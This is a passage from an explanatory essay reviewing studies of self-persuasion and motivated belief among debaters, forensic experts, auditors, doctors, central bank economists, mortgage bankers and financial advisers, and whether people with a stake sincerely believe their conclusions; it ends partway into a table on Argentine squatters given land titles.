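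The debaters listened to the other side, and at the online competitions the average number of opposing arguments they could name rose from 2.8 to 3.5. Their political disagreements also seem to have shrunk. Before the debate, people whose politics matched the motion were 4.6 points more likely to believe the facts that supported it. Afterwards, the gap was only 1.4 points. Many of the debaters had just spent an hour arguing against their own politics. The researchers suggest that a disagreement lasts through a debate only if the debate gives people a reason to keep it up.

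More experienced debaters showed a factual gap of 4 points, compared with 10 points for less experienced ones. But the two groups had almost the same gap in confidence, about 6 points, even though they were predicting other people's debates and so had no reason to count on their own skill. Experience was not randomly assigned, so other differences between the groups may explain the smaller factual gap. Veterans may know more facts, or people who are easily carried away may give up debating sooner.

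Knowing about the bias doesn't seem to remove it. The researchers asked adjudicators, most of them experienced debaters, to predict the gaps at the online competitions. The adjudicators predicted 10.5 points for facts and 7.7 for confidence; the actual gaps were 7.8 and 7.2.

If Trivers is right, debaters who believe in their side should also do better. Adjudicators gave slightly higher scores to speakers whose beliefs matched the side they drew, but the estimated gain was only about 0.03 for each standard deviation of belief, and it was not statistically significant. It is unclear whether the 0.03 is in standard deviations or in points on the adjudicators' scale of 60 to 100, but it is tiny either way. The gain was about the same for beliefs that debaters held before they knew their side. Debaters who already agree with the side they draw may know more about it, and would then speak better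 without any self-deception.

### Would a liar have stopped for 50 euros?

To test whether debaters were exaggerating out of loyalty to their team, the researchers randomly varied the accuracy prize in the online competitions. The factual gap was 7.5 points with the 5-euro prize and 8.1 with the 50-euro prize. The debaters may have been sincere, since a prize ten times as large should have led liars to answer more accurately.

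But the cost is still small even when multiplied by ten. Under the quadratic scoring rule, a debater who believes 50% and reports 57% loses 0.07², or about half a percentage point, which is worth 25 cents when the prize is 50 euros.

| Exaggeration | Cost with a 5-euro prize | Cost with a 50-euro prize |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 points | 0.6 cents | 6 cents |
| 7 points | 2.5 cents | 25 cents |
| 35 points | 61 cents | 6.13 euros |

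If both sides exaggerate equally, each debater needs to add only 3.5 points to produce a seven-point gap. A random draw decides which answers count for payment, so a debater with ten answers at the higher prize would lose less than a cent on average by adding 3.5 points to one of them.

The same gap could arise if one debater in ten exaggerated by 35 points and everyone else was honest. Each of those few would lose six euros if the draw picked an exaggerated answer, so the larger prize gives them a real reason to stop. The experiment is therefore better evidence against a few debaters exaggerating a lot than against many exaggerating slightly.

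It also tells us something about liars who weigh the money carefully. Suppose that looking loyal is worth a constant amount per point of exaggeration. The best exaggeration for such a debater is then

d = b / 2M

where M is the prize and b is what an exaggeration of 100 points would be worth, in euros, if it cost nothing. With ten times the prize, d is a tenth as large. If calculated lies of this kind explained the whole factual gap, it should have dropped from 7.5 points to less than one, and the results are precise enough to rule that out. They can't rule out that such lies explain half of it. The gap in confidence did drop, from 9.0 points to 5.0. This may be chance, but the data are also compatible with a true drop of nine tenths.

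So the tenfold prize makes it unlikely that the factual gap is entirely calculated lies. But it is little evidence against debaters shading their answers slightly without thinking about the cents they might lose. Schwardmann and colleagues put the cost of self-persuasion much higher, at about two euros with the large prize, because debaters won less often than adjudicators who answered the same questions. But the adjudicators may have known more, and a debater deciding whether to lie would compare the lie with their own honest answer.

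The objection applies even more strongly to the Munich experiment. Its prize was 3 euros, and under its payment rule a contestant who exaggerated by four points lost about a quarter of a cent on average.

The debaters' answers when they had less reason to pretend are better evidence that they were sincere. On the second day of the online competitions, they again answered the factual questions they had seen at the start. According to Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in the *Online Appendix for "Self-Persuasion"*, they still leaned towards the sides they had argued, by 4.1 points. Most of those debates had ended the day before, and anyone who wanted to look consistent would have repeated their original answers. The researchers also asked debaters to guess the purpose of the study. Without the 75 who guessed it, the gaps before the debate were almost unchanged, at 6.9 points for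 facts and 5.7 for confidence. Debaters also reported more arguments for the other side after the debate than before it, which they would have been unlikely to do if they only wanted to seem loyal.

None of this excludes a little exaggeration, but it would be surprising if exaggeration were the whole explanation.

However, a sincere shift in belief need not be self-deception. Before the debate, debaters had thought of almost one more argument, on average, for their own side than for the other. The researchers estimate that this imbalance explains 44% of the gap in confidence but only 14% of the gap in factual beliefs. Counting arguments is a crude measure because one good argument may matter more than three bad ones.

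Zhang and Rand (2024), in *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People*, planned a more direct test. They would pay some participants to write persuasive messages about a social issue, and others only to summarise the arguments on one side. If people deceive themselves in order to persuade, the persuaders should change their minds more. If spending time with one-sided arguments is enough, the summarisers should change theirs about as much. Zhang and Rand gave their conclusion in the title of their 2025 paper, *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception*. This favours Mercier and Sperber's view that people can talk themselves into a position without needing to believe it.

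### Wanting status and having power

Most of these experiments paid participants in money, even when the task was to impress someone. The debaters competed for standing, but both sides could win it equally, and the researchers didn't compare debaters who cared a lot about standing with those who cared less. The gap between the sides shows the effect of having to argue a position, and it might have been the same if the debaters had argued for cash.

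*A Status-Enhancement Account of Overconfidence* (2012), by the psychologist Cameron Anderson and his colleagues, reports six studies. Several found that overconfident people gained higher status in groups and behaved in ways that made them look competent. The fifth study measured people's desire for status, and the sixth tried to strengthen it. People with a stronger desire for status were more overconfident.

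The experiment that tried to strengthen people's desire for status comes closest of these studies to testing whether status changes belief, but the researchers didn't offer participants any status. Participants then rated themselves against others on skills that help people get ahead in business. They weren't paid for accuracy, so some may have been boasting, which would be natural after thinking about getting ahead.

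A later study by Sean Murphy and others, which Soldà and colleagues cite, partly supports the idea that overconfidence brings status. It followed 894 high school boys over two school years and found that those who overrated their sporting ability became more popular. Scientific American adds that overrating one's intelligence had no such effect, perhaps because the boys cared more about sport. It is also possible that teammates flattered some boys into overrating themselves and later made them popular. Either way, the study doesn't show that wanting to be popular made anyone overconfident.

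Power can make people overconfident even when they already have it and don't need to believe anything to get it. In *Power and Overconfident Decision-Making* (2012), Nathanael Fast and colleagues reported five experiments in which they asked people to recall having power, measured their power at work or assigned them to more or less powerful roles. Those with power were more overconfident and lost money as a result, which suggests that their confidence was sincere. The effect disappeared when the researchers made powerful people feel incompetent in the area where they had power, so power seems to work by changing how people feel about themselves. This could explain why a senior manager is too sure of a forecast, but not why the forecast favours the manager's own division.

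Three of the five experiments relied on asking people to remember a time when they had power, and Anderson's team used a similar kind of prompt. Other researchers have failed to reproduce several well-known results that depended on such prompts. Neither the finding about desire for status nor the one about power seems to have had a large independent replication like the 39-laboratory test of the dissonance method.

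The evidence on status is thinner than the evidence on money. The studies of status and power mostly measure how highly people rate their own abilities and judgement. An insurance agent whose colleagues all admire whole life policies may well come to admire them too, but these studies don't test whether esteem can change a person's mind about a product. An experiment comparable to those with paid advisers would offer people the real esteem of their peers for giving a particular answer to a factual question, then pay them to report in private what they believe.

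## Auditors, forensic experts, doctors and researchers

Unlike the people in most of these experiments, auditors, expert witnesses, doctors and scientists have a duty to be impartial. They train for years, work under rules that require them to ignore who is paying, and can lose a licence or a reputation if they are caught taking sides. There is good evidence that their conclusions still tend to favour whoever pays. There is less evidence that they believe those conclusions, because researchers usually see only the report, the prescription or the published paper.

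### Forensic experts who thought they had a side

American courts often ask psychologists and psychiatrists how dangerous an offender is. In some states their answer helps decide whether the state can keep a sex offender locked up after his sentence ends. Daniel Murrie and Marcus Boccaccini found that opposing experts in real cases tended to score the same offender in their own side's favor. Murrie and Boccaccini pointed out in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (2014) that lawyers may simply have hired experts whose attitudes they liked.

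Experts also choose their clients. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about death penalty cases. Those who strongly opposed the death penalty were more willing to work for the defence and more likely to turn down capital cases altogether, while supporters were more willing to take them for any client. Two experts could therefore sincerely contradict each other in court without the fee having influenced either.

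To rule out selection, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, deceived 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the experts received free training in two methods of assessing risk and returned three weeks later to score case files for $100 each. A lawyer met each expert for 15 minutes and told half of them, chosen at random, that he was working for the prosecution, and the rest that he was working for the defence. Everyone then scored the same three files from real past cases, and some scored a fourth. Only four experts guessed that the legal case was invented.

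One of the methods, the PCL-R, is a psychopathy checklist with a maximum score of 40. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored the three main offenders about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest standardised effect was 0.85, so if scores follow a bell curve, a random prosecution expert would give a higher score than a random defence expert about 73% of the time. The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a trial might, and in 29% of the pairs the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher. Boccaccini said that ordinary measurement error would produce a gap that large in fewer than 3% of pairs.

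The other method, the Static-99R, is more structured and leaves less to the expert's judgement. According to Palo Alto University, the side an expert worked for affected its scores less. Little's formula would predict this, since a wish can shift a conclusion further when the evidence is less conclusive.

Random assignment rules out selection, and the identical files rule out most ordinary learning, although the lawyer gave each side a different talk. Lying is harder to rule out, because the experts gave their scores to a lawyer who was paying them, and nobody asked for a separate private opinion or paid for accuracy. An expert who wanted to please the lawyer could have knowingly scored the doubtful items a little higher. Murrie believes the bias is unconscious, according to PBS. When he and Boccaccini later sent the experts their results, most thought other people were the biased ones. Those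 in public jobs suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones. That fits self-deception, but experts who had deliberately shaded their scores would have been unlikely to admit it.

An expert can also score honestly but report the score selectively. Caroline Chevalier and colleagues surveyed 109 experts for a study summarised in Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation*. Those who usually worked for the defence were more likely to favour reporting a score in ways that made the risk look as low as possible. The researchers did not assign the experts to sides, so selection may explain part of the difference.

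Bradley McAuliff and Jeana Arter came closer to separating what experts say from what they think. They sent 100 experts on witness suggestibility a police interview with a five-year-old girl in a simulated abuse case, according to Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*. They randomly assigned each expert to one side of the case and to a version of the interview in which the officer questioned the girl either well or badly. The experts described what they would focus on in court, and separately rated the girl's accuracy and the quality of the interview.

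The planned testimony favoured the side that had hired the expert when the interview was sound, but not when it was full of leading questions. The experts' ratings did not differ significantly between the sides in either case, so the experts may have changed their emphasis without changing their minds, much as a lawyer does. But with about 50 experts on each side, the study would probably have missed a shift in the ratings of a third of a standard deviation, which is as large as some of the effects in the persuasion experiments.

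Allegiance may also be weaker when a question has a definite answer. In *The Potential of Blind Collaborative Justice*, Wong, Aharoni and colleagues (2015) gave scientists a hypothetical theft case that let them calculate the probability that the defendant had used a certain stairwell. The 580 usable responses showed only modest evidence of bias towards the side each scientist had been assigned. Most respondents got the calculation wrong. Among those who had not been told what a panel of experts had concluded, 88% of the answers were incorrect.

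### Auditors and their clients

Investors rely on auditors to check a company's accounts, but the company is the auditor's client. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave five difficult cases to 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. In one case, a sports retailer had sold lifetime memberships and counted all the fees as income for that year. Half the auditors read that they were the company's external auditor, and the other half read that an outside investor had hired them. Nine auditors later asked the researchers not to use their answers.

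Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. That is about 1.5 approvals in five cases instead of 1, and a standardised effect of about 0.37, calculated from the reported averages and spread. The auditors' own estimates of the right figures differed in the same direction, but that difference could be chance.

The auditors had reason to be careful, because the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had collapsed after a criminal conviction. They also had little reason to lie, since the client was imaginary and could not reward them. But nobody paid them for accuracy, so some may have been acting out a role. The study also had no neutral group, so the auditors working for the investor may have been too strict,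 rather than the others too lenient.

Moore and his co-authors tested private belief with 112 members of the public rather than professionals. They put them into groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same information about a company. The agents advised on its price, and the buyer and seller then negotiated. Each agent also gave a private valuation that only the experimenter would see. Agents earned an extra $3 if this valuation was within $3 million of $14 million, the value that a panel of accounting and finance professors had settled on.

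| | Buyer's agents | Seller's agents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public advice: the most a buyer should pay | $12.6 million | $20.0 million | $7.4 million |
| Public advice: the least a seller should accept | $9.4 million | $16.2 million | $6.8 million |
| Private valuation | $9.8 million | $17.6 million | $7.8 million |

The gap was at least as large in private as in public, which suggests that the agents were not just exaggerating for their clients. The accuracy payment was also worth having, since some agents earned only a flat $9 for the whole job. Debaters in the persuasion experiments, by contrast, could shade their answers at a cost of only a few cents.

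The agents on a flat fee gained nothing from favouring their clients, yet the kind of payment made no clear difference to the private gap. Moore and colleagues concluded that answering to a client mattered more than money. If they are right, paying advisers a salary instead of a commission isn't enough to make them impartial. However, only 56 participants were agents, divided among three kinds of payment and two sides, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of pay.

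In another experiment with 112 new participants, every agent received a flat fee. The private valuations still differed, at $16.5 million for sellers' agents and $11.3 million for buyers' agents. Agents could also bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure. Of all the agents, 57% took the bet, but only 25% were that close. They knew that their role had affected them, but they underestimated how much. Their own estimates of the bias accounted for only about $1.8 million of the $5.2 million gap between the two sides.

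The researchers mention that agents may also have wanted to be consistent with the advice they had just given in public. They could have tested this by asking some agents for a private valuation before they gave any advice. Even if consistency explains part of the gap, an agent who gives up money to stay consistent in a report the client will never see is not simply lying for the client.

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) had earlier proposed a theory of "moral seduction", in which professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. The experiments with agents fit this theory, but no experiment here paid working professionals for accurate private judgements.

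| Experiment | Participants | Measure of private judgement | Standardised effect of side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murrie and colleagues | 108 forensic experts | None | Up to 0.85 |
| McAuliff and Arter | 100 experts on witness suggestibility | Ratings of the evidence, without payment for accuracy | Not significant for the ratings |
| Moore and colleagues | 130 auditors | None | 0.37 |
| Moore and colleagues, varying pay | 56 agents, not professionals | Secret valuation, with payment for accuracy | 1.2 |
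| Moore and colleagues, flat fee | 56 agents, not professionals | Secret valuation, with payment for accuracy | 1.0 |

(The last three effects are calculated from the averages and standard deviations that Moore and colleagues reported.)

### Doctors and free lunches

Drug and device companies reported paying American doctors, other clinicians and teaching hospitals $3.92 billion in 2025 for purposes other than research, according to PALTmed (2026). Doctors who receive such payments prescribe more of the companies' drugs, but that alone doesn't prove the payments are the cause, because sales representatives seek out doctors who already prescribe a lot.

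Carey, Daly and Li (2024), in *Nothing for Something*, compared each doctor's prescribing just before and after a payment from a drug company. They linked the payments to Medicare records for more than 20,000 doctors who gave cancer drugs between 2014 and 2018. Nearly all the payments (97%) were meals, usually provided while a representative described a drug, and 90% were worth less than $35. Spending on the promoted drug rose by 4% over the following year. The increase started in the month of the payment and had faded within a year. This timing makes it hard to argue that the companies were merely picking doctors who would have prescribed more anyway.

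The extra spending had no detectable effect on survival. Carey and colleagues could rule out a fall in one-year mortality of more than 0.74 percentage points. Doctors who received a payment also began giving cancer drugs to patients who were less likely to die, which should have improved their survival figures even if the drugs did nothing. If the representatives had taught doctors to choose better drugs, one would expect some improvement in survival, though it might not have shown up within a year or two, and patients could have benefited in other ways.

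These pharmacy records show what doctors prescribed, but not whether their beliefs changed. The lunch may have convinced one doctor that the drug works better than its rivals. Another may prescribe it to return a favour, with no change of opinion. A third may consider two drugs equally good and choose the one whose name comes to mind first. The effect is also small. If a doctor used to give a drug to 25 patients, a 4% rise means one more patient. A doctor who was undecided about that patient could change the prescription without changing any general belief about the drug.

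Huang, Li and Basu investigated the motive in *The role of physician altruism in the physician-industry relationship* by having 267 doctors repeatedly divide money between themselves and a stranger. They classed the 18% who clearly put the stranger first as altruistic. The other doctors received an average of $1,775 more a year from companies than the altruistic ones, and prescribed more of a drug after a payment connected with it. The altruistic doctors did not prescribe more after such payments, and in one comparison they prescribed less.

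If payments affected prescribing only through the information that came with them, both selfish and altruistic doctors should have responded. Both groups did prescribe more after payments for cardiovascular drugs, which have few close substitutes, so representatives may have given them useful information about those drugs. For other drugs, the results suggest that self-interest matters, though the altruistic group had only about 48 doctors. The results don't show whether selfish doctors knowingly prescribe a drug to keep the payments coming or are quicker to believe good things about a company that buys them lunch.

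Jason Dana and George Loewenstein's 2003 paper *A Social Science Perspective on Gifts to Physicians From Industry* argued that this kind of bias is mostly unintended, based on psychological experiments such as Loewenstein's lawsuit study with Babcock. Dana and Loewenstein thought small gifts could influence doctors because doctors don't think of them as bribes. If doctors sold their prescriptions deliberately, small gifts would be harmless, because no doctor would risk a patient's health for so little.

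The cancer study supports them on this point, since few cancer specialists seem likely to knowingly give a patient the wrong drug in return for a $35 meal. But a small gift could also influence doctors through politeness or by reminding them of the drug's name, without creating a motivated belief. Researchers could test this directly by paying doctors to estimate how much a drug had extended patients' lives in clinical trials, then comparing the estimates of those who had recently had lunch with the company's representative with the estimates of those whose lunch was still to come.

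Loewenstein and others did find evidence of motivated bias when doctors judged conflict-of-interest rules meant for their own profession, and financial planners showed a stronger bias of the same kind, according to Medical Xpress (2012). Here too, doctors who dislike a rule have a reason to call it bad, whatever they privately think.

### Who pays for a drug trial

Companies that make drugs and medical devices also pay for much of the research on them. Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers on the subject in Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017). Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that a product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of independent studies had favourable results, about 63% of sponsored ones would.

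Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored studies and others on most standard measures of quality. The sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means hiding from patients and researchers who is receiving which treatment. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists ways a sponsor can still influence the outcome, including the choice of question, the analysis and selective reporting.

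Many of these don't require anyone to believe anything false. A company can compare its drug with a weak alternative, and the scientists who run the trial can measure the difference honestly. It may also pay for large trials only when early tests look promising, in which case the sponsored drugs really are better on average. Or it can leave disappointing results unpublished. Suppose a company runs 100 trials and half of them go well. If it publishes all 50 good results but only 29 of the 50 bad ones, 63% of its published trials will be favourable. That would be enough to account for the difference in results, even if every scientist involved were impartial.

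Conclusions matched results 17% less often in sponsored studies than in other studies. The choice of question or a missing trial can't easily explain this gap, because the authors had their own results in front of them. They may have been too impressed by a result they were hoping for, or a company employee may have written the final paragraph with sales in mind. The comparison rests on only six papers, none of which could show what the authors privately thought.

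### Central banks and the economists they employ

Economists at central banks often study their own employer's policies. After the 2008 financial crisis, several central banks bought large quantities of bonds to stimulate the economy, a policy called quantitative easing (QE). *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2020) found that papers by central bank researchers reported larger effects on output and inflation than papers by academics did, and used more positive language in their summaries. Martin Weale and Tomasz Wieladek re-examined the comparison, and Fabo and colleagues published a follow-up in 2023, subtitled "Robust Evidence".

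Fabo's team also found that central bank researchers who reported larger effects of QE on output later had more successful careers. In a survey, central banks said that their managers were substantially involved in producing research. An ambitious central bank economist therefore has some reason to find that QE works. Promotion brings standing and influence as well as money, so the data can't show which of these matters most.

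The central bank economists may not have persuaded themselves of their findings. People who already think well of central banks may be more likely to work for one, and those who find large effects may be more likely to stay. Managers may ask for some topics, discourage others, or suggest changes to a draft. Ability could also explain the link with careers, if abler economists both detect the effects more reliably and get promoted. Nobody knows the true effect of QE, so the gap alone doesn't show whether the central banks' estimates are too high or the academics' too low. Academics have careers to think about too, and some may gain more from criticising a central bank than from agreeing with it.

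Researchers could separate these explanations by following economists who move between universities and central banks. If their estimates changed after the move, selection could not be the only explanation. If the estimates changed back after a later move, that would suggest the employer influenced them, though it still wouldn't show whether the economists had changed their beliefs or only what they published.

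### Scientists who want a good result

Scientists can have a stake in a result even when no company or bank is paying for it. In *Confessions of a Motivated Reasoner*, Josh May argues that their motive is usually status rather than money. A clean, exciting finding helps a scientist's career, supports a favourite theory and gives graduate students a better chance in a difficult job market. May thinks some researchers deliberately lower their standards to get ahead, but that many more sincerely believe their choices are justified, at least at the time.

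He mentions several such choices, including reporting results selectively and thinking up a hypothesis after seeing the data. Researchers can easily do this in good faith. Suppose a researcher tests a useless treatment on five unrelated outcomes. Each has a 5% chance of looking statistically significant by luck, so the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If one does, the researcher may decide that this outcome always mattered most, perhaps even remember having expected it, and then publish a false finding while believing it is true.

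May is a philosopher writing partly from experience, and he doesn't count how many scientists fool themselves and how many deceive others knowingly. His example is a set of experiments that seemed to show that a disgusting smell makes people judge others more harshly. He thinks many theorists overlooked the flaws because the results were striking. A later review found that the published results did not hold up well in unpublished studies. The theorists probably weren't lying, since many based their arguments on other people's experiments and had no data of their own to fake.

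May admits he enjoyed exposing the flaws, partly because he wanted to prove his ability and partly because the experiments supported his philosophical opponents. So a desire for status can also make people look harder for mistakes, at least in work they want to see fail.

Researchers' later work can help show whether they believe their own results. Someone who has invented data has little reason to spend three years and most of a grant following up the result, because they know there is nothing to discover. A scientist who does spend that much on a false result probably believed it.

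## What people with a financial stake did with their own money and votes

How bankers and financial advisers use their own savings is better evidence of their beliefs than anything they tell a client. An adviser who knows that a product is poor value can gain by praising it, but would lose money by buying it. Scientists who follow up a false result give weaker evidence of what they believe, because they are mostly spending grant money rather than their own.

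A private purchase works like a study that pays people for correct answers, but with far more money at stake than researchers can afford to offer. Someone who paid $762,000 for a house just before prices fell by 30% lost about $229,000.

A purchase tells us less about a buyer's beliefs than a stated probability would, though, because it shows only that the buyer's doubts were too weak to prevent it. Suppose the buyer of this house would gain $60,000 from it, in enjoyment and rising value, if prices held up. Buying makes sense as long as the chance of a crash is below 60 / (60 + 229), or about 21%. A banker would therefore buy the house whether he thought a crash was 1% or 15% likely. Yet a 15% chance might be enough to make selling mortgage investments to a pension fund reckless.

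People also buy things for reasons unrelated to what they expect, such as needing somewhere to live. So researchers compare insiders with similar people who have less of a stake or less inside knowledge.

### Mortgage specialists and their own homes

During the American housing boom, banks bundled mortgages into bonds and sold them to investors, a practice called securitisation. House prices in 20 large metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30% over the next five years. Many people suspected afterwards that the bankers who dealt in these bonds had seen the crash coming. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) examined what such bankers had done with their own homes.

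The study covered 400 securitisation managers drawn from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas at the start of 2006. Most were vice presidents or managing directors, senior enough to know the market but below the top executives. One comparison group was 400 analysts who covered large companies other than housebuilders, worked for similar firms and also profited from the boom. The other was 400 lawyers of similar age and location who did not specialise in property. Public records showed which homes each person had bought and sold.

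Cheng and colleagues checked whether managers sold their homes between 2004 and 2006, as those who foresaw the crash could have done. Because moving is expensive and nobody can time a crash exactly, they also checked whether managers at least avoided buying a second home or moving to a more expensive one. They excluded first-home purchases because people often buy a first home when they reach a certain stage of life, whatever they think of prices.

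| Transactions per 100 homeowners | Securitisation managers | Equity analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Bought a second or more expensive home, 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| Bought a second or more expensive home, 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
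| Bought a second or more expensive home, 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

The managers showed no sign of selling early. In all three years they bought a second home or a more expensive one more often than either comparison group, although only the gap with the analysts in 2005 was clearly larger than chance would explain. The evidence that the managers were no more worried than other people is therefore stronger than the evidence that they were more optimistic.

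Cheng and colleagues also compared each person's returns from 2000 to 2010 with what they would have earned by keeping their original homes and never trading. All three groups lost by trading, and the managers lost 2.7 percentage points more than the analysts. Among the managers, those who issued mortgage investments did about 6 points worse than those who bought them. If the issuers had known the whole housing market was about to collapse, they would probably have done better.

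### Could they have known and bought anyway?

The managers were earning more during the boom, and someone with a large bonus might buy a beach house despite doubts about the housing market. The average income of managers who bought homes rose 37%, from $246,000 before the boom to $339,000 during it, compared with 16% for the analysts. But managers who expected a housing crash should also have expected their own pay to fall, and should have bought cheaper homes relative to their income. The homes they bought cost an average of 3.2 times their income before the boom and 3.4 times during it, and the analysts' ratio rose by the same amount. The incomes come from mortgage applications and are probably too low. In 2007 and 2008 the managers were much quicker than the other groups to sell homes they had bought during the boom. The extra sales came mainly from people who had lost their jobs, which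 suggests that the managers had expected the good years to last.

The managers may have protected themselves in ways that property records don't show, such as by betting against housebuilders' shares. Cheng and colleagues could not see the rest of the managers' finances, though they point out that such bets were costly and imperfect. The managers don't seem to have passed the risk to their lenders, since the typical loan was close to 80% of the price in all three groups.

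The managers may also have known a lot about bad mortgages but little about the wider market. Many of the worst loans went to subprime borrowers, people with poor credit whose lives were very different from a managing director's. A trader could have known that the loans behind a particular bond were bad and still expected house prices in a comfortable suburb to stay steady. Some people in the business called their products garbage in emails that emerged in later lawsuits. The home purchases are good evidence that these managers did not foresee a general crash, but they don't show that the managers were honest about the bonds.

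The sample may also miss people who became convinced in 2004 that the business was heading for disaster and left it, since they would have had no reason to attend the conference in 2006.

Even if the managers were sincere, their bonuses may not have been the reason. Cheng and colleagues say their tests can't show why the managers were unaware of the danger. The crash may have been hard to foresee from the information anyone had. In a preliminary version of the paper, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) found that real estate lawyers had done better with their own homes than the managers had, which is slight evidence against this explanation. But real estate lawyers may simply be good at buying houses, and the comparison doesn't appear in the main text of the published article.

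Managers at the firms whose shares did worst in the crisis also did almost 7 percentage points worse with their own homes than managers at the firms whose shares did best. This pattern could come from collective denial, with colleagues sharing the same unfounded optimism, or from selection, if some firms hired optimists and then lost money because of them.

### Advisers who bought what they recommended

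Researchers can check whether financial advisers buy the same funds they recommend, whereas the securitisation managers did not have to recommend their own houses to anyone. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) uses the records of more than 4,000 advisers and almost 500,000 clients at two Canadian firms between 1999 and 2013. The advisers earned commissions on the funds they sold, and Canadian law did not require them to put their clients' interests first. Most kept their own savings at the same firm, and clients could see those savings only if the adviser chose to show them.

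The advisers' own funds charged an average of 2.44% a year, and their clients' funds charged 2.35%. Both groups earned about 3% a year less than a benchmark of market investments with similar risk. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2018) reported in a draft of the paper that advisers kept only 1.2% of their fund investments in passive funds, mainly cheap index funds that follow the market, and the rest in funds whose managers try to beat it.

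Advisers receive the commissions on their personal purchases, which raised their returns by about 0.66 percentage points a year. Even with these commissions included, their returns were about 3% below the benchmark.

A cynical adviser might hold bad funds in order to be able to tell clients "I own this myself". The draft describes several findings that make this unlikely:

- More than 400 advisers left the business during the study, and nearly 90% of them kept their accounts. They still put over 98% of their fund investments into actively managed funds, and still chose funds about as expensive as before for their type.
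- Advisers with large savings of their own had the most to lose from such a trick, but they invested more like their clients than other advisers did.
- The funds that advisers bought only for themselves were slightly more expensive than the ones they bought only for clients. They would have earned about 0.75 percentage points more a year by copying their clients' portfolios exactly.

The last finding is the hardest to explain if advisers knew the funds were bad, because former advisers no longer had any need to sell them. Former advisers might keep old investments out of habit or pride, as some advisers in the commission experiments may have done, but the draft also measured their new purchases.

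### Switches that served the adviser

Advisers who sincerely believe in a product may still be dishonest about other things. *Costly Financial Advice* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2015), an earlier paper from the same project, found that advisers sometimes made trades that benefited only themselves.

Many clients held funds with a penalty for selling early, which typically began at 5% of the investment and disappeared after seven years. While a client stayed in such a fund, the adviser usually received 0.5% of the investment's value each year. Once the penalty was gone, the adviser could move the client to another kind of fund that paid the adviser 1% a year.

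In most months, clients sold between 1% and 2% of the funds they still held, but sales jumped at the seven-year mark, when the penalty ended. About 78% of the sales at seven years led to the purchase of another fund of the same type, compared with about 27% in other months. (These figures combine two probabilities that the paper gives separately.) Most clients who sold at seven years therefore ended up with much the same investment, rather than spending the money or trying something different, and the advisers often got a pay rise.

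These advisers could still have believed in actively managed funds. An adviser who thinks two funds are equally good can choose the one that pays them more without changing any belief. Some may have rationalised the switch by deciding the new fund was a little better.

Linnainmaa and colleagues concluded that beliefs mattered more than conflicts of interest. Differences in advisers' pay explained 0.4% of the variation in how strongly their clients favoured funds that had recently done well. Adding the advisers' own taste for such funds raised this to 11.2%. But these figures don't measure how much commissions matter. Advisers in this system generally earned commissions, so comparing those who earned more with those who earned less can't show what they would all have believed on a salary.

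### Did the commissions create the belief?

The advisers' losses show that many of them were sincerely wrong, but training or selection could explain their mistake as well as pay could. People who think it is easy to beat the market have more reason to become financial advisers than people who think everyone should buy and hold an index fund.

The 2018 draft includes data on advisers who had been clients of the firms before they began advising, about 130 to 210 people depending on the measure. They already put about 99% of their fund investments into actively managed funds. Their choices changed little when they took up the job and stayed fairly stable over the following years. So the belief seems to have come before the commissions, and the firms don't seem to have taught it. Some of these people may have picked it up earlier from an adviser of their own, or while working at the firm in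 another role.

The advisers' belief may not have been unusual. Index funds had only 1.5% of the Canadian mutual fund market, so most investors behaved as though they shared it. Commissions might have helped the belief persist by giving advisers a reason not to question it, but these records don't show whether that happened.

The finding that advisers are sincere is welcome news for an industry facing bans on commissions. Previtero disclosed that five financial institutions had provided data and 55,000 Canadian dollars in research support to Western University, where he then worked.

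### Squatters who were given land

To find out whether a stake changes beliefs, researchers need chance to decide who gets it, and chance more or less decided this on the outskirts of Buenos Aires. In 1981 about 1,800 landless families occupied wasteland there. They thought the state owned it, but it belonged to 13 private owners. In 1984 the province passed a law to take the land from its owners, with compensation, and give it to the families. Eight owners accepted the compensation, and five went to court.

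The families on the eight owners' land received legal titles a few years later. Most of those on the disputed land were still waiting two decades after the occupation. No family could have known in 1981 which owners would fight, and the two groups were similar in age, education and family background.

Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky compared what the lucky and unlucky families said about money, success and other people in *The Formation of Beliefs* (2007). The figures below come from their 2004 draft, *Property Rights and Beliefs*, which analysed 313 households that had arrived before the owners made their decisions. The researchers also asked a sample of people from across Buenos Aires the same questions.

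| Share who agreed | Squatters without titles | Squatters with titles | Buenos Aires residents |
|---|---|---|---|
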